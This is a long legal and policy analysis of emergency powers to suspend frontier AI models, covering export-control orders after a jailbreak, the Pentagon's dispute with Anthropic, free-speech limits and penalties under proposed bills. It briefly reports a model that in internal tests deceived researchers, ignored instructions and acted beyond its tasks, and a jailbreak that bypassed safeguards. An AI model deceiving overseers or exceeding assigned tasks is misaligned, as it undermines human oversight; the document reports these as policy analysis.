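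These are mainly powers to make companies produce or disclose things. A president who wanted to stop a model might try to allocate its developer's chips to defense work, leaving too few to run the model. A court would probably ask whether the government really needed the chips. The power to demand information is more promising, since it could give officials the internal records they would need before deciding to suspend a model, but they would need separate authority to suspend it.

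Export controls were therefore the most usable tool in June, mostly because a Secretary can impose an "is informed" requirement with one confidential letter. The sanctions system has no close equivalent.

### A voluntary review that is hard to refuse

Ten days before the letter, the president had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for voluntary cooperation instead. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) describes a program in which developers would give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. National security officials had until August 1 to set up a classified process for measuring models' abilities and deciding which models counted as "covered frontier models". The executive order expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

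After June 12, a developer had reason to doubt how voluntary the review was. In late June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request and without an export order. OpenAI agreed while its main competitor's best models were still offline, but it complained that such reviews were not sustainable.

August 1 passed without a publicly confirmed framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had an unpublished framework by October, and calls it a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute, which need access to new models to test them.

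The government has good reasons to keep parts of such a framework secret. A public list of the exact hacking tests would help developers train for them and might help attackers. But the government could publish which models need a review, how long it takes and what happens if a company declines. Without that information, a smaller developer may not know that the rules apply to it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat Anthropic and OpenAI alike.

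### The government's case

The strongest point in the government's favor is how quickly it acted. Jassy spoke to Bessent on a Thursday, and the models were off by Friday night. If Amazon had found a way to unlock everything Mythos 5 could do, attackers could have used it during a week of hearings.

Officials also could not have known on that Friday how serious the jailbreak was. Testers had bypassed the safeguards within days of release, and the public model had the same underlying abilities as the restricted one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. It was reasonable for officials to want the model offline until someone had checked.

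Later checks favored Anthropic. The company reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. These are Anthropic's own tests, and it had much to gain from the result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also urged the government to lift the order. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If a Chinese model could already do the same work, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners would have denied China very little.

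Secrecy justifies keeping the details from the public, since officials should not publish a working jailbreak and may have had intelligence about Chinese access that they could not reveal. But it is a poor reason to withhold the details from Anthropic, which had to fix the flaw and already had Amazon's warning about it.

The executive also does not need export controls to act quickly and in secret, since the FRONTIER Act would allow both. Using the older law instead lets it avoid the written finding and the deadline. The bill's exclusivity clause is meant to prevent that.

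### What the order lacked

Before the order, no published standard set out how bad a jailbreak had to be for the government to act. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough, no developer could release a frontier model, because every safeguard in the industry has some weakness of that kind. It has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easily others could find them.

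The June jailbreak shows how such a scale would help without settling every case. If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak would score low on added capability. But it might score high on ease of discovery, because it consisted of little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Officials and the company could still disagree about which score mattered more, but they would be using the same criteria.

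The order also had no formal finding behind it, at least none that the government showed to Anthropic. According to Politico, officials believed they had "proof" in Amazon's report. In a written finding, they would have had to explain why the report showed a danger specific to Fable 5, a claim Anthropic disputed from the first day.

Finally, the June letter set no time limit, so the license requirement would have continued until the department sent another letter. The suspension lasted 18 days, less than the 45 days that a provisional order could last under the FRONTIER Act, but it ended quickly because both sides wanted it to. Anthropic was losing business, and a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. A smaller developer would not have had daily talks with the government, and officials would have faced few consequences for leaving its model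 offline until the autumn.

These gaps also make it hard to rule out favoritism. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindication of the Pentagon's decision to cut ties with Anthropic. Concern about the jailbreak may still have been sincere, since the first warning came from one of the company's own investors. But a company that suspects a grudge has no written standard it can use to prove it. In August a group of senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, asked the administration what standards and legal powers it would use to restrict models, and how a company could challenge a restriction.

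Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the letter arrived that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

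## The case against a standing power to suspend models

Opponents of a standing power to suspend models argue that officials could use it for political favoritism, that halting a model can restrain speech, and that a mistaken halt would send customers to foreign competitors. Their best evidence is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had already been in court for three months when Amodei asked for protection against political favoritism. Few people make all of these arguments, and some of those quoted here objected to one particular law or order.

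### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While those terms were in force, officials praised the model and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

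On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treats the company as a danger to national security, while the second treats it as essential.

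Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Formal designations under two procurement laws followed on March 3. The next day Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating: "I think we are very close here."

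None of this suspended a model, and the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. The dispute matters for emergency orders because Hegseth used a law with safeguards much like those in the FRONTIER Act. The law required him to determine in writing that excluding the company was necessary and that milder measures were not reasonably available, and to notify Congress. He signed the determination and sent the letters to Congress. But the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, and nothing in the record showed what milder measures anyone had considered. Having to make a written finding did little to restrain Hegseth until a judge examined his.

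### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under one of the laws must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Lin blocked the measures on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On August 27, she ruled for the company on nearly all its claims.

Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In a memorandum, the government complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". It also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the model is running on the department's systems, and the government did not rebut that evidence. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, Lin had written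 in March that if the department was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude".

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority required no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and could build in restrictions the department did not want. The judges also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had questioned the retaliation claim in March.

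The two courts applied different definitions, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, which refers to an "adversary". But they disagreed about why the government acted. Lin read the public insults and the timing as proof of a grudge. The appeals judges were more deferential, writing that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the risks, as quoted in The Next Web's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

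Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but it doesn't explain why a contractor's unrelated business with Anthropic had to stop.

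According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to give in to the Secretary or risk the same label. Burke Kappler of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, similarly argues in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turned a safeguard against foreign espionage into a potential means of coercing suppliers. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Samuel Morse, in Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

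### Could an emergency order serve a grudge?

The D.C. Circuit's ruling shows how broadly an official can read a security law. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", yet the majority applied the word to restrictions that Anthropic had openly stated. The FRONTIER Act's list of dangerous conduct includes evading a user's control, so a hostile Secretary might try to apply that provision to a model that refuses military instructions. The case would be weak, because a model that refuses as its developer trained it to is hardly evading control, and the Secretary would still have to find a material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage.

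The ruling also creates a problem for the AI Kill Switch Act. Michael doubted whether Anthropic could be trusted not to make its software stop working, but the Act would require large developers to be able to shut down the systems it covers. Under the majority's reading, a developer that built the required controls into a model the Pentagon used might give the Pentagon a reason to designate it a supply-chain risk. Congress could prevent this by specifying that shutdown controls required by law do not count as such a risk.

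Some supporters of regulation also worry about favoritism. Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that CAIP's 2024 model law would let permit officials consider an applicant's reputation, and thought this could be "a prelude to denying Elon Musk a permit". Officials can always find a reason to distrust a company, but it is harder for them to invent the results of a test that outsiders can repeat. An emergency power is therefore safer if it depends on specific evidence about a model rather than on trust in its developer.

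But refusing to create a new power would not have protected Anthropic. Hegseth acted under procurement law, and the Commerce Department forced two models offline in June under export controls. Opponents of a standing power would also have to limit these older laws, as the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause partly does. Otherwise officials could still punish a company but would lack a lawful procedure for dealing with a dangerous model.

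### Would halting a model restrain speech?

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the 2024 model law an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech in advance, instead of punishing it afterward. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that publication would damage national security.

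To apply this rule to a model, opponents have to identify whose speech an order would stop. It could be the developer's. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and other civil liberties and technology groups argued that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's choices about how to design Claude. On this view, a developer that decides what a model will and won't write resembles an editor who decides what a newspaper will print. The speech could also be the users', since people use chatbots to find information and to write. An order against a popular model would interrupt millions of conversations, nearly all of them harmless.

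The closest precedents date from the 1990s, when the United States regulated strong encryption software much like a weapon. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, and the government told him he needed a license to publish its source code. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas. They also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, without firm deadlines or court review.

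The decision provides less support than it seems to, because the panel limited it to source code and the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the full court never decided the case.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. In his case, the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but held that judges must also consider what the code does. It said they should uphold a restriction if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and goes no further than that purpose requires.

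Supporters of an emergency power can cite Junger's case in reply. They can argue that if a model can break into a power company's computers, an order to stop it targets the break-ins, not any speech by the model or its developer. In 2001 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, used similar reasoning to uphold an injunction against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech, but found that the injunction targeted its function.

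An AI agent that runs commands on a server is less like speech than a program printed on a web page. An order against training or internal use would also suppress very little that the public could have read.

The reply works less well when a model is dangerous because of what it tells people, such as how to make a pathogen. Courts have sometimes allowed restraints on such information. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. There is little other precedent on information about weapons, and none on a system that also discusses unrelated subjects such as poetry and elections.

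The free speech argument would probably not defeat every emergency order, but it should affect how officials write them. A court is more likely to accept an order that blocks hacking requests than one that turns off a general chatbot, because the narrower order leaves harmless speech alone. An order against a model for its political answers should fail. The objection to unlimited discretion in Bernstein's case also favors the FRONTIER Act, with its deadlines and written criteria, over the June order. The Commerce Department issued that order under the same body of regulations that the Ninth Circuit panel had criticized.

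### Would a halt hand the lead to competitors?

After the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, Matt Schruers, chief executive of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned of "substantial business uncertainty" for American companies, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation argued in a court brief, drafted by the law firm BCLP, that the government was denying Anthropic the scale it needs to compete with global rivals.

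Both were talking about procurement measures, but a suspension would cut off more customers than a ban on government work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that customers reacted quickly to the procurement measures. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about them, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

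This is good evidence that a mistaken halt would be expensive for the developer, but weaker evidence that America would lose its lead, because customers who leave one American company can go to another. Foreign developers would gain more if the government halted several American companies at once or stopped a training run for months. The competition argument is therefore much stronger against a general moratorium than against a 45-day order for one model.

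Open-weight models strengthen the argument, because a suspension could push some users from a model the government can monitor and stop to a downloadable one it cannot. Before suspending a model, officials should ask whether a freely available one can already do the same dangerous thing. If so, the order may cause a lot of disruption and prevent very little harm. If the suspended model is far ahead of those freely available, the order gains time to prepare.

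### Letting companies hold back their own models

The alternative that requires the least law is to rely on developers. On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites the *Wall Street Journal* and adds that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

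A company can act this way within minutes, and usually has better evidence than any official. OpenAI found the problem before the public had access, while most emergency orders would probably come after release. The decision is also impressive because OpenAI gave up sales of a model that customers expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

Still, the decision was easier because OpenAI had other new products to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. A company that was falling behind and running out of money would be under more pressure to launch. Holding back a release also does not stop internal use, which can be dangerous too, as the Hugging Face breach showed. And because withholding is voluntary, it offers no protection against a firm that refuses to do it.

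### Private certification

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposed a way to reward careful companies without giving officials direct control of their models. The government would authorize private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort liability, the duty to compensate people they injure, when customers misuse their models. Several private bodies would compete to certify developers, under safeguards meant to stop them from lowering their standards to attract more.

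Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models, because developers change their models almost every week and may soon update them continuously. The same objection applies to emergency orders, which have to name a model. The FRONTIER Act partly solves this by extending an order to modified and derived versions, but an inspector would still have to tell the versions apart. A certifier that examined the whole company could also look at its research practices and how it uses models internally.

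Certification would work slowly, through standards and audits, although a certifier that saw something alarming could presumably withdraw its approval within days. The company would then lose its legal protection and perhaps some customers, but it could keep running the model. A firm that had never joined would lose nothing. Ball's proposed protection covers only misuse by customers, so a certified developer would still be liable if its own agent escaped and caused damage.

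### Liability after harm

Liability can apply to every developer, including those that refuse certification. If a model injures someone, the victim can sue, and a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to prevent it. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for using liability to address catastrophic risks. A company that destroys the world will never pay damages, so Weil would let courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, based on the disaster the company had risked.

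The threat of a lawsuit can affect a company's decisions before anyone is hurt, but the lawsuit itself may take years. Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because no company can pay more than it is worth. It would not stop a firm that expected a dangerous model's profits to exceed the damages it was likely to pay. Damages would come afterward, so anyone who wanted the model turned off in the meantime would need an injunction.

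### An injunction from a judge

The closest substitute for the emergency order is Anthropic's draft bill, under which the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge to suspend a model. The department needs a law of this kind because no federal statute now prohibits running a frontier model merely for being dangerous, and a judge usually cannot issue an injunction without a legal claim to base it on.

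In an emergency, a federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order the same day without hearing the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. Contested cases are slower. Judge Lin took 17 days to issue her preliminary injunction, and the D.C. Circuit took four weeks to reject Anthropic's request to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The temporary order is essential because a procedure that took that long would be useless for stopping a model that was attacking hospitals.

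Unlike the other alternatives, an injunction also works against a firm that refuses to comply. The judge can hold the firm in contempt, impose fines that grow every day and jail executives until they obey. In the hardest cases, an injunction therefore gives the government much the same ability to stop a model as an emergency order, but an official has to convince a judge first.

Whether that is worth the delay depends on how carefully judges would examine the government's request. A judge who hears only the government's lawyers, late at night and without technical advisers, may sign whatever they submit, and the D.C. Circuit's decision suggests that some judges would defer to the executive even after a full hearing. But the lawyers would have to submit sworn evidence of an immediate danger. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic on February 27, three days before Michael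 finished the four-page memorandum that became the government's whole case.

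## Why operating after actual notice is treated as a knowing violation

A developer that kept running a suspended model might say that it never heard of the order, misread it, thought it was invalid, or could not stop in time. American law usually punishes a deliberate breach more harshly than an accidental one, so the strength of these excuses depends on what the firm knew. If the firm had actual notice, it cannot claim that it never heard of the order, and its other excuses are weaker.

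### What a firm knows once it has the order

If Congress simply made it illegal to operate a dangerous model, a developer could break the law by honest mistake, because experts often cannot tell whether a model is dangerous. An emergency order replaces that judgment with an instruction, such as "end all outside access to model X by 6 p.m. on Friday". To know that it is in breach, the firm only has to know that the order exists, that it covers X, and that X is still serving customers after the deadline. The order supplies the first two facts, and the firm will usually know the third because it runs the model.

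The violation is knowing even if the firm sincerely believes that X is safe, because the order forbids running X whether or not it is dangerous. If a health inspector closes a restaurant and the owner reopens it the same evening, the owner has knowingly broken the closure order, even if the kitchen is clean.

This reasoning depends on how clear the order is. It works well for the model the order names, but less well for derived models, because a developer might know exactly how it trained a successor and still not know whether the order covers that successor.

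Courts can resolve this kind of doubt by clarifying the injunction. In the *One11 Imports v. NuOp Clarification Order* (2016), a federal judge in New York explained that a court may do this to prevent "unwitting contempt", meaning disobedience by someone who did not realize the injunction covered them. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent procedure. A developer could apply to have the order lifted for the successor, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to answer within 14 days, but a simple right to ask what the order covers would be better.

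### Service and actual notice

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d)(2), the usual American rule on who must obey a court order, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them. It binds each of these people only if they receive actual notice of it "by personal service or otherwise". The words "or otherwise" mean that a phone call or an email can be enough, so a person can't escape an injunction by hiding from whoever is delivering it.

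Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act uses similar language for outsiders but is stricter with the developer. Serving the order on the developer immediately binds the developer, its affiliates, and their successors and assigns (companies that take over their business or rights), even if nobody at these companies has read it. Anyone else is bound only if they join in the prohibited work with actual notice of the order.

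The rule is rightly strict with the developer, which could otherwise gain time by delaying opening the order. It is harsher on affiliates, because a subsidiary in London could be in breach for hours before anyone there heard of an order served in San Francisco, and the bill does not excuse that delay. Section 8 also does not explain how the Secretary must serve an order, or whether a midnight email to the general counsel would count. Congress could avoid disputes about service by requiring each frontier developer to name someone who can accept an order at any hour.

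Under the bill, an order does not bind a developer until the government serves it, even if the developer already knows about it. If a newspaper published a leaked order at noon and the government served it at three o'clock, the developer could lawfully run the model for those three hours.

The bill's definition of an affiliate also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covers companies linked by control "through an intermediary", so read literally, it excludes a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. An order would still apply to that subsidiary if it had actual notice and continued the prohibited work, but service alone would not be enough.

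An order under the AI Kill Switch Act applies to the company at issue. The bill has no rule on service, actual notice, affiliates or outsiders.

### Knowing and willful violations

The Supreme Court explained what "knowingly" usually means in *United States v. International Minerals* (1971). A company had shipped corrosive acids without describing them properly in the shipping papers, and the law punished anyone who "knowingly violates" the shipping regulations. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove the company knew what it was shipping, but not that it knew about the regulation, because anyone who deals in dangerous acids should expect rules about them. A shipper who honestly thought the containers held distilled water would not be guilty.

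"Willfully" usually requires more than "knowingly." In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the defendant had other people buy pistols for him, promised them he would file off the serial numbers, and resold the guns without a license. The Court held that prosecutors had to show he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew about the federal licensing law.

Tax crimes have an even stricter test. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing tax returns and claimed to believe that wages were not income. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a genuine misunderstanding of the tax code would be a defense, even if it was unreasonable. But Cheek's belief that the income tax was unconstitutional was no defense, because it showed that he knew what the law required and had concluded that the law was invalid. He could have challenged the tax in court by paying it and suing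 for a refund.

A chief executive might read an emergency order and keep the model running because she is sure the law behind it is unconstitutional. She would be in the same position as Cheek with his constitutional theory. Her case is a little better if she believes the Secretary skipped a step the statute requires, since she can claim she thought she was acting lawfully, which is the issue under the *Bryan* test. Prosecutors would reply that she understood the command and ignored the procedure for contesting it. They would probably win, although whether she could challenge the order's validity at her trial is a separate question.

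An honest misreading is a much better defense. If her lawyers had studied the training records and concluded that the successor was not a derived model, she would not have broken the order willfully, even if a court later disagreed.

Mistakes of that kind should be rare, because anyone who has read an emergency order usually knows what must stop and that the law requires it. With most regulations, by contrast, a company can know what it is doing without knowing that a rule forbids it.

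Federal mine safety law reflects this difference. Under section 820(d) of title 30 of the US Code, a mine operator commits a crime by *willfully* violating a safety standard. For certain orders, including an inspector's order to withdraw miners from imminent danger, a *knowing* violation is enough. Mining standards are numerous and technical, so an operator can overlook one, but a withdrawal order concerns a specific danger at its own mine.

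The FRONTIER Act would require willfulness even for breach of an order, so it would be more lenient than mining law on the defendant's state of mind. That is reasonable because the Act would allow up to ten years in prison, while a first offense under the mining provision carries up to one. Congress could also adopt the mining rule for a lesser offense, with a maximum sentence of perhaps a year, to cover executives who knowingly keep a model running but honestly rely on bad legal advice.

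The bill does not define "willfully", and the Court acknowledged in *Bryan* that the word's meaning varies with context. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds only that willful violations "are criminal". A judge would probably use the *Bryan* test, but a defendant facing ten years in prison would argue for the stricter *Cheek* test. A one-sentence definition in the bill would prevent lengthy litigation over which test applies.

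The criminal clause punishes anyone who willfully violates an order, or who "willfully directs, induces, or procures" a violation. A summary on an online forum wrongly describes the clause as applying to a person with actual notice, a phrase that appears only in the list of people whom an order binds. The difference between willfulness and actual notice usually matters little, since nobody can willfully disobey an order they don't know about. It could matter for someone who suspected that an order existed and deliberately avoided finding out.

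### Executives who would rather not know

American courts treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as though they knew it. In the leading modern case, the civil dispute *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company had copied a French competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. Drawing on criminal law, the Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

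An executive who expects an order and tells the mailroom to hold all government letters until Monday meets both conditions. So does one who hears that the suspended model may still be running on a research cluster and then orders the usage logs turned off. An executive who never thinks to check the cluster is careless, perhaps seriously so, but not willfully blind.

Export control rules similarly define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. The June letter to Anthropic named both models, so it would be hard to dispute what the company knew.

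In a large company, the legal team may know about the order while only the infrastructure team knows that a copy of the model is still running. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. The bank had failed to report a customer's repeated cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each made by presenting several smaller checks at once. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew.

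Combining what different employees know stops a company from avoiding guilt by keeping its departments apart, but it can also lead to a conviction when no individual has knowingly done wrong. The D.C. Circuit rejected the approach for that reason in a 2010 fraud case. The First Circuit, in a case against a bank, did not treat combined knowledge as proof of willfulness. It looked for evidence of the bank's intent and found some in its indifference to its reporting duties. Prosecutors accusing a developer of willfully breaking an order would have a much stronger case with an email showing that one manager knew about both the order and the running copy.

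That email could be hard to find. The Commerce Department could not demand it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (Canary Institute, 2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act also drops the June draft's whistleblower protections. An employee could send a warning through the bill's confidential channel for incident reports, but the bill would not stop the company from firing her for it. The Justice Department could obtain internal messages through a lawsuit or a grand jury, but it would first need a reason to look. The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security subpoena the messages itself.

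### The penalties

The 2024 model law had the harshest criminal penalty. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, anyone who ignored an emergency order by failing to take the steps within their power to comply would commit a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. He wondered whether the penalties needed to be so severe, but guessed that they were acceptable because the government would have to prove that the person had knowingly broken the rules or openly defied them.

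The two bills now before the House and the export control laws compare as follows:

| | Maximum civil penalty | State of mind for civil penalty | Maximum prison term | State of mind for prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | $10 million per violation per day | None required | 10 years | Willful |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $20 million per day | None required, but culpability affects the amount | None | Not applicable |
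| Export Control Reform Act | About $375,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if greater | Generally none required | 20 years | Willful |

Neither bill uses the word "knowingly" for breach of an emergency order. A developer that breached an order by accident would still owe a civil penalty. Proof of actual notice would mainly affect the size of that penalty and whether anyone went to prison.

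The U.S. House text of the Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider the company's culpability, record and good-faith efforts to comply, and whether it reported the violation voluntarily. The FRONTIER Act has no such list, although its penalty is a maximum and a judge could set a much lower one. Congress should add the list to the FRONTIER Act because it gives a company that discovers a breach a reason to report it.

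The FRONTIER Act sets a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation. Its rule that each day counts as a separate violation applies only to the civil penalty, so prosecutors could not assume that defying an order for 30 days was 30 crimes. But a general federal law allows a criminal fine of up to twice what the offender gained, which could be far more than $1 million for a large developer.

### What thirty days of defiance would cost

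For a 30-day breach, the maximum civil penalty would be $300 million under the FRONTIER Act and $600 million under the Kill Switch Act. These figures assume a single continuing violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government might count each model or each affiliate separately, which would multiply the total.

A firm with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, or $4.1 billion in 30 days. The FRONTIER Act's penalty would be about 7 percent of that revenue, and the Kill Switch Act's would be about 15 percent. The firm would care more about profit, though, and the suspended model would bring in only part of the revenue. If the model accounted for a third of it, or about $46 million a day, the firm would need a profit margin of 22 percent on the model to cover the FRONTIER Act's penalty and 44 percent to cover the Kill Switch Act's.

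The largest developers might be able to treat the fines as a cost of doing business, especially if they expected to lose customers permanently by shutting down. Smaller developers could not, because for a firm earning $3.65 billion a year, the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine would equal its entire daily revenue.

Export controls handle this better because the maximum penalty rises with the value of the sale. If a quarter of the $50 billion firm's revenue came from transactions that an order prohibited, the maximum would be about $68 million a day. The law that officials stretched to cover Anthropic in June could therefore cost a very large developer more than either bill written for AI. Congress could fix this by setting the maximum at $10 million a day or twice the revenue from the suspended model, whichever is greater.

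The FRONTIER Act's penalties include prison as well as financial penalties, and executives cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. The Attorney General could also sue in Washington. If the Attorney General proved that someone had broken an order or was about to, the judge would have to issue an injunction, even without the usual proof of irreparable harm. A firm that defied the injunction would be in contempt of court.

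The Kill Switch Act's enforcement provisions are weaker. Homeland Security could impose a penalty only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and no individual would face prison. The department could ask the Attorney General to sue for "appropriate relief", which presumably includes an injunction, but a judge would not have to grant one.

### An engineer who hears by email

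Suppose the government serves a FRONTIER Act order on a developer's general counsel at two o'clock, and twenty minutes later the company emails all its staff to stop using the model. An engineer reads the email but lets a long experiment already running on the model finish overnight.

The company is in breach because the order bound it at two o'clock. The engineer is probably in breach too. Unlike Rule 65, the bill does not list employees among the people an order can bind, but she seems to qualify as another person acting in concert with the developer after actual notice. In principle, she would owe up to $10 million a day herself. That is absurd for someone on a salary, so Congress should set a lower maximum for individuals.

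If she had not yet read the email, she had no actual notice of the order and would owe nothing personally. Investigators could check whether she had opened the email or mentioned the order to a colleague.

Her state of mind is less clear if the email was badly written. If the company told staff only to cut off customers, although the order also covered internal use, she would know that an order existed but not that it applied to her experiment. Knowing of the order might be enough to bind her, but it would not make her breach willful. A company can avoid this problem by attaching the order to the email.

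An employee would have a good defense to a criminal charge if her manager had told her to let the experiment finish because the lawyers had approved it. A manager who had made up the approval would not have that defense, because the bill punishes anyone who willfully directs a violation. Mowshowitz hoped that prosecutors enforcing the 2024 model law would likewise pursue senior people before an engineer who had disregarded a permit's conditions.

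### A cloud company that hosts the model

A cloud company that runs copies of the model on its own machines is harder to classify. It is an affiliate only if it and the developer are under some form of common control. If the developer ignored the order and the cloud company knowingly kept providing the machines, the company would appear to be acting in concert with the developer. In a case described in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Civil Contempt Orders Against Non-Parties in Parallel Proceedings*, Judge Jed Rakoff held someone who was not a party to the lawsuit in contempt for helping to violate an injunction.

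If the developer obeys and asks the host to stop, a host that refuses could argue that it has its own license and customers and is now acting against the developer's wishes. The lightbox dispute behind the *One11 Imports* order offers some support for this argument. According to Steptoe's *Judge Oetken Preliminary Injunction Winner in Trademark Case Cannot Direct Third-Party Retailers*, a company that had won an injunction against a rival's light-up sign began telling shops to stop selling it. The judge ruled that the injunction did not allow this, because the company had offered no evidence that the shops were in active concert with its rival, and selling the sign was not enough by itself.

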